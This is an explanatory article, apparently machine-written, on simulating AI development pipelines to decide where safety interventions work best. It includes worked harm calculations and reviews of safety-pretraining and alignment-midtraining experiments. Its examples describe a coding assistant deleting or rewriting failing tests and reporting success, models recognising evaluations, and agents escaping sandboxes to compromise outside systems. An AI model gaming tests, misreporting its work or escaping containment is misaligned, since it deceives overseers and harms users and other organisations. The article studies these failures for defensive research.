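# Simulating the path of AI systems from training to deployment to find where intervention works best

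## The stages before release and the ways to simulate them

Companies build general-purpose AI systems in stages. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Its developer then tests it, uses it internally and releases it to customers. The *development pipeline* is the series of stages from the first training run to wide use, including the loops from later stages back to new training. An *intervention point* is a place in the pipeline where a developer or an outside overseer can change, stop or monitor the system.

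According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers already combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring after release, so that the failure of one does less damage. They still have to decide how to divide a limited budget among them. An engineer could spend a month cleaning the training data or writing better tests, and the two may not prevent the same amount of harm. To compare interventions, researchers use *pipeline simulators*, which are calculations, programs or small-scale experiments that imitate one or more stages.

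### From raw data to wide use

In a hypothetical example, a programmer describes a bug to a coding assistant. The assistant opens the project's files, edits the code, runs the unit tests (small programs that check whether the code works) and reports the result. Its maker is particularly worried that the assistant may delete the failing test instead of repairing the code, and then report success.

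The first stage is pretraining, in which developers train a model on text and code, mostly from the internet. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), pretraining is often the stage that needs the most computation and data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly released language model, describes a pretraining mix of 6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is too much for people to read, so developers use automatic filters. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they try to remove duplicates, harmful content, private material, and examples that contain dangerous knowledge. The maker of the coding assistant could remove collections of malware at this stage, or change the order in which the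 model sees different kinds of data. The Singapore Consensus cites evidence that such choices greatly affect what a model can do and what it tends to do, though the size of web data makes them hard to control.

Midtraining comes between general pretraining and the final tuning of the assistant. The developer trains the base model further on a smaller, more specialised body of data, and the result is still a base model, but one better prepared for its later job. For a coding assistant, useful data includes agent traces, which are records of earlier AI agents at work, with each action followed by whatever the computer returned. Much of this returned material is long and noisy, such as file dumps, test logs and error messages. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared midtraining runs in which the model did and did not have to predict this material, because predicting it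 may take capacity away from learning the agent's own actions. The developer therefore chooses both which traces to include and which parts of them the model learns from. If the developer carelessly includes traces in which an agent deletes a failing unit test and then declares the job finished, the model may learn to do the same.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning turn the base model into an assistant. According to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), developers usually fine-tune first, on selected pairs of prompts and good responses, which encourages the model to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's choices between two answers, or from an automatic check where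 a computer can verify the solution, as in mathematics. The developer controls the examples, the tasks and the score.

That score is a *proxy*, a measurement used in place of the property that matters. The maker of the coding assistant wants code that works, but rewards code that passes the unit tests. The two usually agree, but not when the model deletes the test. Deleting it still counts as a success under the proxy, so if the model ever happens to do this, reinforcement learning will strengthen the habit.

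Evaluation takes a finished candidate model and produces a set of scores and a decision. The model no longer changes at this stage, but the developer can still change the tests, the pass mark and the choice to go ahead. Two quantities describe how much this stage achieves. The *base rate* is the share of candidate models that have a given fault before testing, and the *detection rate* is the probability that a test or monitor flags a model that has the fault. Suppose the company trains twenty versions of its assistant and four of them delete unit tests. The base rate is 20%. If the evaluation flags three of the four, the estimated detection rate is 75%, though the estimate is rough because it comes from so few models. In practice the company knows neither rate, because it doesn't know which versions are faulty. Researchers simulating this stage can assume values for both rates, or deliberately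 plant the fault in some models and count how many of those are flagged.

A further difficulty is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to suit, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AAP's press release on the report. Coding tests may be especially easy to recognise. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled traditional evaluations, including the coding benchmark SWE-Bench, as tests almost every time. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it, but one that did would lower the detection rate without any visible sign in the scores.

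Internal use often begins before customers see anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as developers' use of AI models in their own research, development and operations, including internal testing. The coding assistant now works on the company's own software, perhaps on the programs that will train its successor. This stage produces engineers' complaints, activity logs and a good deal of new code. The developer can tighten the assistant's permissions, confine it to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or add a monitor that reads its actions.

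The next stage is a staged rollout, in which the company releases the assistant to growing groups of users and can stop or return everyone to the previous version at each step. It might offer the assistant to 1% of its customers, look at the complaints and monitoring data, and then go on to 10%. In wide use, the assistant receives requests and works on codebases that no test covered, and the company collects conversation logs and incident reports. The company can still filter outputs, rewrite the standing instructions or withdraw the product, although by then customers depend on it.

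This order is a simplification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the stages often overlap and that different developers sometimes carry them out. A small firm that builds its coding assistant on another company's base model cannot influence pretraining, so it can only intervene at later stages.

### The loops back to training

When the coding assistant fails an evaluation, its maker usually goes back to training and chooses how far back to start. Raschka, in *What are the main stages of building a large language model*, advises developers to keep the original base checkpoint, a saved copy of the model after pretraining, so they can measure what each later stage changed and restart with a different recipe. Restarting from that copy removes a fault introduced by the reward, but not one that was already present after pretraining.

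A second loop runs from a released model to the next one through data. OpenAI has documented a mostly harmless example. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, the company found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to reinforcement learning for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward for that personality was a proxy for playful style, and in 76.2% of the audited datasets it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

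The habit also grew in replies without the personality. OpenAI attributes this partly to developers reusing model outputs as fine-tuning examples, so that the model learns to imitate a tic that was earlier rewarded. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing the tic. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. The better point to intervene had passed for that model, so OpenAI had to rely on a written instruction in the prompt for Codex, its coding agent.

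### Where a fault enters, shows and does harm

The goblins entered at one stage and were noticed at another, which is common. Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, a guide to security risks in AI development, lists separately where each of 15 risks is introduced, where it is exposed and where an organisation can mitigate it. Its term "exposed" covers both the engineer who recognises a problem and the user who runs into it. A table for choosing where to intervene needs separate columns for these two cases, because the company has to retrain the model if an evaluation catches a fault, whereas the customer is harmed if the same fault gets through.

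| Fault | Enters | Could first be seen | Does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented assistant deletes unit tests | Midtraining traces, then the reward in reinforcement learning | Evaluation, if the evaluators compare the unit tests before and after | Customers' software |
| Creature words in OpenAI's models | Reward for one personality | Reinforcement learning, by comparing rewarded answers; OpenAI noticed after release | Wide use, mildly |
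| Poisoned training data, as Google describes it | Before or during data collection, processing, training or storage | Data filtering, training or evaluation | Use of the model, through wrong or malicious outputs |
| OpenAI's agents break out of a test environment | Weak containment and monitoring around the model | Internal testing | Internal testing, at another company |

The last row refers to July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during internal testing and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Charnock and colleagues also list three incidents at Anthropic and one reported at Meta in which models reached outside systems from misconfigured evaluation environments. Even a cautious staged rollout would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents, and a simulator that starts counting harm at release would miss them.

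The table also shows that "intervene as early as possible" is incomplete advice, because early interventions depend on detecting faults at later stages, at least for faults that nobody foresaw. The maker of the coding assistant can remove the bad traces before midtraining with little effort, but it has to know what to look for, and it will probably learn that from a later stage.

### Why developers simulate, and with what

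The direct way to compare two interventions would be to train the assistant twice, once with cleaner data and once with more testing, then release both versions and count the failures. This is too expensive for most purposes. Pretraining is often the most expensive stage, and the company would need several pairs of runs because a single pair could differ by chance.

The failures are also hard to count. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A sample of a million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of containing one. Counting serious failures also means letting them happen. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote, in a passage that Charnock and colleagues quote, that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". That describes only OpenAI's own losses.

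Researchers have used five kinds of simulator, which differ mainly in how much of the pipeline they imitate and how much they take as given.

A probability calculation uses a few assumed rates to work out how often a faulty model gets through, and a reader can check every step and change any number. The blog post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* supposes that 90% of candidate models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their developers intended. It also supposes that a test fails 90% of the misaligned models and passes 90% of the others. Out of 100 candidates, 9 good ones and 9 bad ones pass. A developer who discards each model that fails and trains a new one therefore ends up with a good model half the time, compared with one time in ten without the test. The calculation models evaluation and the loop back to training, but treats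 training itself as a fixed source of independent candidates. One commenter on the post doubted that the candidates are independent, because most of a developer's ideas may fail together if the problem is hard.

In a random-draw simulation, also called a Monte Carlo simulation, a program decides by chance what happens to each item at each stage, repeats this many times and counts the outcomes. This method can handle queues, delays and interacting rules that no simple formula covers. *Validating against a misalignment detector* needs one line of arithmetic, but *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates a team of eight software developers who work with AI help. Their changes wait for reviewers, are released in scheduled batches and sometimes carry defects into live use. The researchers can switch off the rule for each mechanism to see what difference it makes. The paper is about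 software delivery, so it applies to the release of an AI model only by analogy, but its structure carries over well enough if candidate models replace code changes and evaluators replace reviewers.

An evolutionary simulation copies a population of artificial models over many generations, favouring those that score well on a test. It can reveal a fault that builds up slowly under selection pressure, meaning how strongly a score determines which models developers keep, copy or build on. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) ran 50 simulations per setting, each with a different random seed. Each "model" is a set of beliefs with numbers attached, so the simulations involve no neural network training.

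Small models trained through a series of stages can produce results that nobody wrote into the program, because they learn. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 600 billion tokens each. They used the same safety interventions but introduced them at different times: at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. They also pretrained a model on only safe data. They tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning and again after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The experiment did not cover internal use or release.

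The main doubt about such work is whether it succeeds at scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, treats it as an open question whether data filtering stays effective and affordable for the largest models. A leading experiment it discusses used a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The review also finds no published system that carries out the full loop of intervening in a training run and re-evaluating the model at scale.

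The fifth kind, replay of real conversations, uses an unreleased model to regenerate the replies in past conversations. Its strength is that the prompts come from actual use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It starts from a finished candidate model and needs conversations from an earlier release, so a company building its first coding assistant would have no logs of its own to replay.

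## How a simulator ranks intervention points: a worked example

The simplest of these simulators is a probability calculation. Even a small one can rank intervention points and show how easily the ranking changes. The example below models evaluation and a staged rollout. It treats training as a fixed source of models, some faulty, and leaves out internal use and the loops back to training. All the numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real developer.

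### The calculation

Suppose the maker of the coding assistant has trained a new candidate model. The base rate, q = 0.10, is the probability that the model is faulty, meaning that it deletes failing unit tests. The evaluation flags a faulty model with detection rate d = 0.8, and the company does not release a flagged model. The company releases an unflagged model in three steps, each to a larger group of customers. A faulty model does 1 unit of harm in the first step, 10 in the second and 100 in the third. At the end of each of the first two steps, a monitor catches the fault with probability m = 0.5. If it does, the company withdraws the model.

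The probability that a candidate is faulty and passes the evaluation is q(1 − d) = 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02. Such a model always does the first unit of harm. It reaches the second step only if the monitor misses it once, and the third only if the monitor misses it twice. The expected harm, meaning the average over many such candidates, is therefore

q(1 − d)[1 + 10(1 − m) + 100(1 − m)²] = 0.02 × (1 + 5 + 25) = 0.62.

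The last step contributes 25 of the 31 units in the bracket, although only a quarter of the faulty models that pass the evaluation reach it.

The company could improve one of the three numbers. Cleaner training data might halve the base rate to 0.05, which halves the expected harm to 0.31. Raising the evaluation's detection rate to 0.9 halves the number of faulty models that get through, so it also reduces the expected harm to 0.31. Raising m to 0.75 reduces it to 0.02 × (1 + 2.5 + 6.25) = 0.195, so monitoring ranks first.

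Better monitoring reduces expected harm the most because the monitor checks twice, so halving its miss rate cuts the probability of reaching the most harmful step to a quarter. This requires the second check to catch the same share of the faults that reach it as the first does. If the monitor misses the same faults both times, the (1 − m)² in the formula becomes (1 − m), and the expected harm starts at 1.12. Better monitoring then lowers it to 0.57 and either of the other improvements lowers it to 0.56, so monitoring no longer has an advantage.

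The formula also counts harm per candidate. If the company trains new candidates until one passes, and the evaluation never rejects a sound one, the expected harm per released model is 0.67. Monitoring still ranks first and lowers this to 0.21. Halving the base rate (0.32) ranks slightly ahead of improving the evaluation (0.34).

### Faults that both checks miss

So far the calculation has assumed that a fault missed by the evaluation is no harder for the monitor to detect than any other fault. Suppose instead that 15% of faulty models have a fault that neither check can detect. For example, the coding assistant might rewrite the failing unit test to accept the wrong answer. If the evaluation and the monitor both check only that every test is still there and passes, neither will flag this.

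The evaluation's overall detection rate is still 0.8, so it misses 20 of every 100 faulty models, as before. But 15 of those 20 are now invisible to the monitor as well. Each of them goes through all three steps and does 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 units of harm. The other 5 do 31 units each on average. The expected harm is

0.10 × (0.15 × 111 + 0.05 × 31) = 1.665 + 0.155 = 1.82.

This is about three times the earlier figure, with the same base rate and the same evaluation score. Better monitoring can reduce only the 0.155, so it brings the total to about 1.71. Halving the base rate reduces both parts and brings the total to 0.91, so it now ranks above better monitoring instead of below it.

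| Improvement | Expected harm if the checks fail independently | Expected harm if both miss the same 15% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 1.82 |
| Halve the base rate to 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Raise the evaluation's detection rate to 0.9 | 0.31 | Impossible; 1.67 at the maximum of 0.85 |
| Raise the monitor's detection rate to 0.75 | 0.195 | 1.71 |
| Add a weak test that catches 40% of all faulty models, invisible ones included | 0.37 | 1.09 |

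A much smaller blind spot would be enough to reverse the order. If a share s of faults is invisible to both checks, halving the base rate gives 0.31 + 4s and better monitoring gives 0.195 + 10.125s. These are equal at s = 0.019, so better monitoring no longer ranks first once about 2% of faulty models are invisible.

The figure of 0.91 for cleaning the data assumes that cleaning removes invisible faults as often as visible ones. If cleaning lowers the base rate to 0.05 by removing only faults that the developer's own tests can find, the expected harm is still 1.73, slightly worse than with better monitoring. Cleaning the data therefore helps much more if it removes a whole class of bad examples, such as every trace in which an agent edits a test.

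*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a general formula for software that one AI system writes and another checks. The probability that a flaw escapes is the product of the two average failure rates plus their covariance, which is positive when the builder tends to make errors in the situations where the checker tends to miss them. The same formula applies to two checks that may share a blind spot. In the example, the evaluation misses 20% of faulty models and the monitor's first look would miss 57.5% of them. If these misses were uncorrelated, both checks would miss 11.5% of faulty models. They both miss 17.5%, so the covariance is 6 percentage points.

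Dividing 17.5 by 11.5 gives about 1.5. Ghanem calls this the coincident-failure ratio, and a value of 1 means the checks fail independently. A developer could estimate it by planting faults in some models and recording which faults each check misses. The estimate would be too low if the developer planted only the kinds of faults it had already thought of. Having separate teams run the checks does not guarantee a ratio of 1, because an outside auditor with its own management and funding may use the same underlying model as the developer.

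Software engineers have known for decades that developing programs separately does not make their failures independent. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. According to Ghanem, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In Eckhardt and Lee's theoretical model, this happens because some inputs are hard for everyone.

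*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) revisited the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random inputs. The programs again shared many failures, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, the vote would have left fewer than one. So a second check that shares weaknesses with the first is still worth having, but multiplying their miss rates can greatly exaggerate its value.

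The evaluator and the monitor may be language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. These quiz results don't show whether a developer's own blind spot is 2% or 15%, but they make zero a poor default assumption.

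Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare two extreme cases. If ten safety methods each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail at once in one case in ten billion when their failures are independent, and in one case in ten when they always fail together. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. The last row of the table supports this. The weak additional test reduces expected harm less than better monitoring does when the checks are independent, but with a shared blind spot it brings expected harm down to 1.09, which even a perfect version of the existing monitor could not do.

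The same problem can affect the base rate. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods by argument rather than experiment, and concluded that three relatively cheap ones share almost all of their failure conditions: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. Adding one of these to another may therefore reduce the base rate less than their separate results suggest.

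### Which numbers matter most

Nobody knows q, d and m exactly, so a ranking based on single values can mislead. Sensitivity analysis examines how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. The easiest method changes one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their starting values. The table below shows the results for the version with independent checks, with each parameter varied over a wide, invented range. The last two columns come from a second method, which varies all three parameters together.

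| Parameter | Range | Expected harm when only this parameter changes | Share of variance from this parameter alone | Share including its interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, q | 0.02 to 0.30 | 0.12 to 1.86 | 25% | 40% |
| Evaluation's detection rate, d | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.16 to 1.55 | 22% | 36% |
| Monitor's detection rate, m | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.14 to 1.46 | 31% | 48% |

Expected harm never exceeds 1.86 when only one parameter changes at a time, but it reaches 0.30 × 0.5 × 73 = 10.95 when all three take their worst values together. Expected harm is the product of the three parameters, so a poor monitor leads to much more harm when many faulty models reach it.

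Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain the weakness geometrically in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. If each parameter's range is one side of a cube, changing one parameter at a time from the centre only reaches points within the sphere that fits inside the cube, and never a corner. This sphere fills about half of the cube with three parameters, but only 0.25% with ten. Changing one parameter at a time is adequate for a linear model, in which a given change in one parameter always has the same effect. In their review of 280 highly cited papers, about a third used this method, although fewer than a tenth of the models were clearly linear.

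Variance-based methods vary all the parameters together and divide the variance of the result, a measure of its spread, among them. A parameter's first-order index is the share by which the variance would fall, on average, if the parameter's true value were known. The total index adds the parameter's interactions with the others. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) notes that the difference between the two indices measures these interactions. For the base rate, the difference is 15 percentage points. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every parameter in it.

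The indices in the table are based on the assumption that every value in a range is equally likely. The formula here is small enough to calculate them exactly, but for larger simulators researchers usually estimate them from random draws. If each run requires training a small model, thousands of runs may take too much compute. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fitting a faster approximation to the simulator and analysing that instead.

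Changing one parameter at a time ranks the base rate as most important, while the variance-based method ranks the monitor first. The first method holds q at 0.10 when it varies the monitor's detection rate. That value is in the lower part of q's range, where the monitor has fewer faulty models to catch, so its quality makes less difference. For these ranges, the company would learn most about its expected harm by measuring the monitor's detection rate more precisely. This is a reason to study the monitor, but it doesn't show that the company should spend money on improving it.

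Neither method could have revealed the shared blind spot, because the first formula has no term for it and its value stays at zero however widely the other parameters vary. Someone has to suspect the dependence and add it to the simulator. Once added, it interacts strongly with monitoring. Better monitoring prevents 0.425 units of harm without a blind spot but only about 0.11 with one.

### Equal cost and false alarms

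Halving the base rate and raising m to 0.75 have different costs, so they should be compared by how much harm each prevents for the same money. With independent checks, better monitoring prevents 0.425 units and halving the base rate prevents 0.31, so monitoring is the better purchase if it costs less than about 1.4 times as much as halving the base rate. With the 15% blind spot, halving the base rate prevents 0.91 units and is the better purchase even at eight times the price of monitoring, provided that the cleaning removes invisible faults too.

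The best use of the next month's budget also depends on what the company has already done. Suppose a month of work can halve the base rate, the evaluation's miss rate or the monitor's miss rate. If the checks are independent, the company should spend the first two months on the monitor, which reduces the expected harm to 0.195 and then to 0.076. It should spend the third month on the base rate or the evaluation, which reduces the harm to 0.038. A third month on the monitor would reduce it only to 0.040, because even a perfect monitor acts too late to prevent the harm of the first step.

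*Pipeline Interventions* (Arunachaleswaran, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) studies how to divide a budget across the stages of a random process, using the example of people moving through school and into jobs. Each layer of the model contains several possible positions, and a table of probabilities governs the move from one layer to the next. A planner can change these probabilities at a cost, within a total budget, to raise the average reward at the end. That reward depends on the product of the tables, so the planner cannot choose the best change for each layer separately. The paper's algorithm works backwards from the last layer and tries different ways of dividing the money between the current layer and the later ones. It gets close to the best solution in reasonable time when each layer has few positions, even if there are many layers. When the number of positions can grow, even approximating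 the best result for the worst-off starting group is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no method to be fast in every case. In this model the next move depends only on the present position. Representing a shared blind spot therefore requires separate positions for visible and invisible faults, and every such distinction adds positions to the layers. The paper also notes that real interventions often cost more the later they come, which is another reason to compare them at equal cost.

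False alarms are another drawback of the evaluation. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound, so it flags 80 faulty models and 45 sound ones, which means more than a third of its alarms are false. Saltelli and colleagues mention the same effect in statistics, where a result that passes the usual 5% threshold can have a one-in-three chance of being wrong if real effects are rare.

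A stricter pass mark might raise the detection rate to 0.9 but also raise the false-alarm rate to 15%. The company would then catch 10 more faulty models and reject 90 more sound ones. With independent checks, the stricter mark prevents 310 units of harm across the 1,000 candidates. If rejecting a sound model causes a loss of more than about 3.4 units through retraining and delay, the change leaves the company worse off.

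Monitoring has this problem to a greater degree because most of the models that reach it are sound. With the original pass mark, 855 sound models and 20 faulty ones go on to the rollout. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate at each of its two checks would stop about 83 of the sound models and catch 15 of the faulty ones. Stopping a sound model may do little harm if it is only paused while an engineer reads the logs, but a lot of harm if customers lose a tool they depend on. Cleaner training data causes no false alarms itself, but it makes the existing alarms less informative. With a base rate of 0.05, more than half of the models the evaluation flags are sound.

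## Intervening during training: experiments on small pipelines

The worked example assumed that cleaner training data would halve the base rate. Nobody can derive that figure on paper, because it depends on what a network learns from the data and how much of that survives the later stages. Researchers therefore train small models through several stages, changing one intervention or its timing and keeping everything else the same. They test the models after each later stage because an effect that is clear in the base model may disappear once the model has learned to follow instructions, or may appear only when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

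The comparison needs a control, a model that goes through the same stages without the intervention, and an estimate of how much two models would differ by chance. Researchers can ask one model the same question several times or, with much more computation, repeat the training with a different random seed. When Sam and colleagues studied the timing of safety data, pretraining each model took 32 H100 processors six to seven days, while a fine-tuning run took four of them about four hours. Pretraining used roughly 300 times as much computation. Most of the experiments below therefore pretrain or midtrain only one model per setting, so their error bars mainly describe variation in a model's answers.

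### When to introduce safety data

The safety data in that study came from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which argues that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them in pretraining. One intervention rewrites harmful web pages to keep the facts but explain why acting on them would be dangerous. Another turns the most harmful passages into pairs of a request and a refusal. A third inserts a warning tag at random places in harmful text, with a 5% chance at each position, so that the model learns to expect the tag when a passage becomes harmful. In *Safety Pretraining*, the full set of interventions reduced the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%.

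The warning tag also allows a safer way of generating answers. Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the model's ten most likely options. SafeBeam instead keeps ten possible continuations at once, checks the probability the model assigns to the warning tag after each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. This only works if the model learned what the tag means during pretraining.

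Sam and colleagues trained on safe data alone until the chosen starting point, then added the interventions, so the models that started at 0% had no safe-only phase. The models that never received the interventions, which the paper labels 100%, correspond to a developer who filters out unsafe material throughout pretraining and does nothing else. Every model then went through the same instruction tuning, which included some refusal examples. The last stage was one pass through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety.

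The best starting point depended on both the stage and the decoding method:

| What the researchers tested | Safest start with ordinary decoding | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under attack by text optimised against each model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

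Timing made the clearest difference after the mathematics fine-tuning. For ordinary decoding at this stage, the paper's main text puts the best start at roughly 20%, but the caption of the corresponding chart puts it at 0% or 20%. With SafeBeam, the best start depended on how the model was tested. The last row of the table covers an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure". Against this attack, SafeBeam worked much better on models that had started at 20% or 60%. A developer who tested SafeBeam only on plainly worded harmful requests would have started at 0% and ended up with a model that is easier to attack in this way.

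Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may acquire more durable safe behaviour if it first trains on general text. SafeBeam depends on the link between harmful content and the tag, and a model that trains with the tag from the beginning has more time to learn that link. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either directly.

These results give an order of preference but not a reliable estimate of the size of the differences. The paper shows attack success rates only in charts, without listing the values. The five seeds behind the error bands for ordinary decoding appear to be five rounds of sampling answers from the same model, and SafeBeam gives the same answer every time, so neither measures how much the result would change if the researchers pretrained again. An early start is also confounded with the amount of safety data, as an appendix acknowledges. A model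 that starts earlier sees more of it in total, so part of the advantage could come from the extra data. The amount of data cannot explain why a 20% or 60% start sometimes beats 0%, though chance could.

The comparison with filtering is clearer. With ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe data was the least safe of all. A possible reason, which Sam and colleagues take from earlier work, is that a model with little understanding of harmful content may be more likely to comply with a harmful request. Filtering alone therefore ranks last among these pretraining interventions, at least when the aim is a model that refuses such requests.

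The researchers also checked for drawbacks by testing the models on harmless requests. Models that received the safety data early refused slightly less often under ordinary decoding. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

Sam and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe text using only the model's internal activations (the numbers that the network computes while it reads). The classifier did better when the interventions began earlier, especially when they included the warning tag. A monitor that reads activations might therefore detect more faults in such a model. The calculation in the previous section leaves out this effect. In the worked example, a change in pretraining could raise the monitor's detection rate m as well as lower the base rate q, so the company cannot always assume that an intervention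 changes only one of the three parameters.

The best time for the coding assistant's maker to start introducing tagged data would depend on who controls the later stages. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can require SafeBeam for every answer, and the results mostly favour starting at the beginning of training. If it publishes the weights, customers will fine-tune the model and decode however they like, and starting about 20% of the way through training looks better.

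### Removing material and adding material

Filtering works much better when the aim is to keep a model from acquiring a capability. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research papers, describes an experiment by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere who trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the largest models, filtering individual tokens increased the computation needed to reach a given level of performance on medical text about 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for filtering whole documents.

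The same experiment compared filtering, an early intervention, with unlearning, a late one that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Filtering was ten times more robust when an adversary fine-tuned the model to bring the knowledge back. It also unexpectedly affected the next stage, in which the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered models produced twice as many refusals as the others and still behaved normally on unrelated prompts.

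The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the poor result for safe-only data. A filtered model can lack medical knowledge and still try to answer a medical question. Removing knowledge is hardly an option for a fault such as deleting unit tests, because an assistant that can edit files can also delete tests. Its maker has to change what the assistant tends to do.

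A team from Geodesic Research, Oxford and Cambridge tried this by changing the material about AI in a model's pretraining data. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the team pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, then gave them multiple-choice questions about situations in which an AI could deceive people, seek power or hide its abilities. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing all discussion of AI from the data reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%.

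Part of the ordering remained after all the models went through the same fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added positive documents had a misalignment rate of 9%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the model trained on more text about badly behaved AI was now less misaligned than the unfiltered one, although it had been more misaligned before fine-tuning. The researchers have no explanation for this reversal, and it may be chance, since each model had only one training run.

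The team also found that adding the positive documents only during the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit. A developer who discovers a fault late could therefore return to a saved checkpoint near the end of pretraining instead of starting again. The result counts against a general preference for intervening as early as possible. However, multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what a model would do with real files and permissions. In addition, the fine-tuning did not address the kinds of misbehaviour in the test, so there was no later data that might have weakened the effect of the early training.

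*Beyond Safe Data* describes another intervention in pretraining, for the case where every document is harmless but the model combines what it has learned in a harmful way. The method inserts short comments at regular intervals on the safety of the preceding text, so that the model learns to assess safety itself. In models of 1.7 billion parameters, this made attacks through prompts or later fine-tuning substantially less successful.

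### When later data overrides midtraining

The late addition of documents about good behaviour has become a technique of its own, called alignment midtraining. The developer trains a base model on texts that describe how an AI system should act and why, hoping that the model will use them to interpret later training examples. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works when the later examples are incomplete or partly wrong.

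Their main experiment is set in a fictional world called Dispatch, where an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk could have either of two motivations. Under "Coin", it keeps costs as low as possible. Under "Charter", it applies a set of fairness rules that never mention price. For example, a crew must be skilled enough for the voyage, and among qualified crews, the one with the fewest voyages this year has priority. The researchers chose a fictional world so that the models would have few associations with it from pretraining.

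Each base model went through three further stages. In midtraining, it trained on documents about either Charter-following or Coin-following clerks, mixed in equal parts with ordinary text. A control model trained only on ordinary text. All the models then received the same instruction tuning. In the last stage, they learned the task from 8,192 examples. In the ambiguous version of this stage, the two motivations always led to the same assignment, so the examples showed how to do the job but not the reason for each choice. The researchers then tested the models on cases where Charter and Coin lead to different assignments.

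Midtraining worked very well in this setting. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters), followed the Charter in 90% of the test cases after 190 million tokens of Charter midtraining, compared with 37% for the control. After Coin midtraining, it made the Coin choice in 92%.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk violates the Charter by picking the cheaper crew. The share of Charter choices fell from 90% to 13%. The next table gives the corresponding results for several model sizes.

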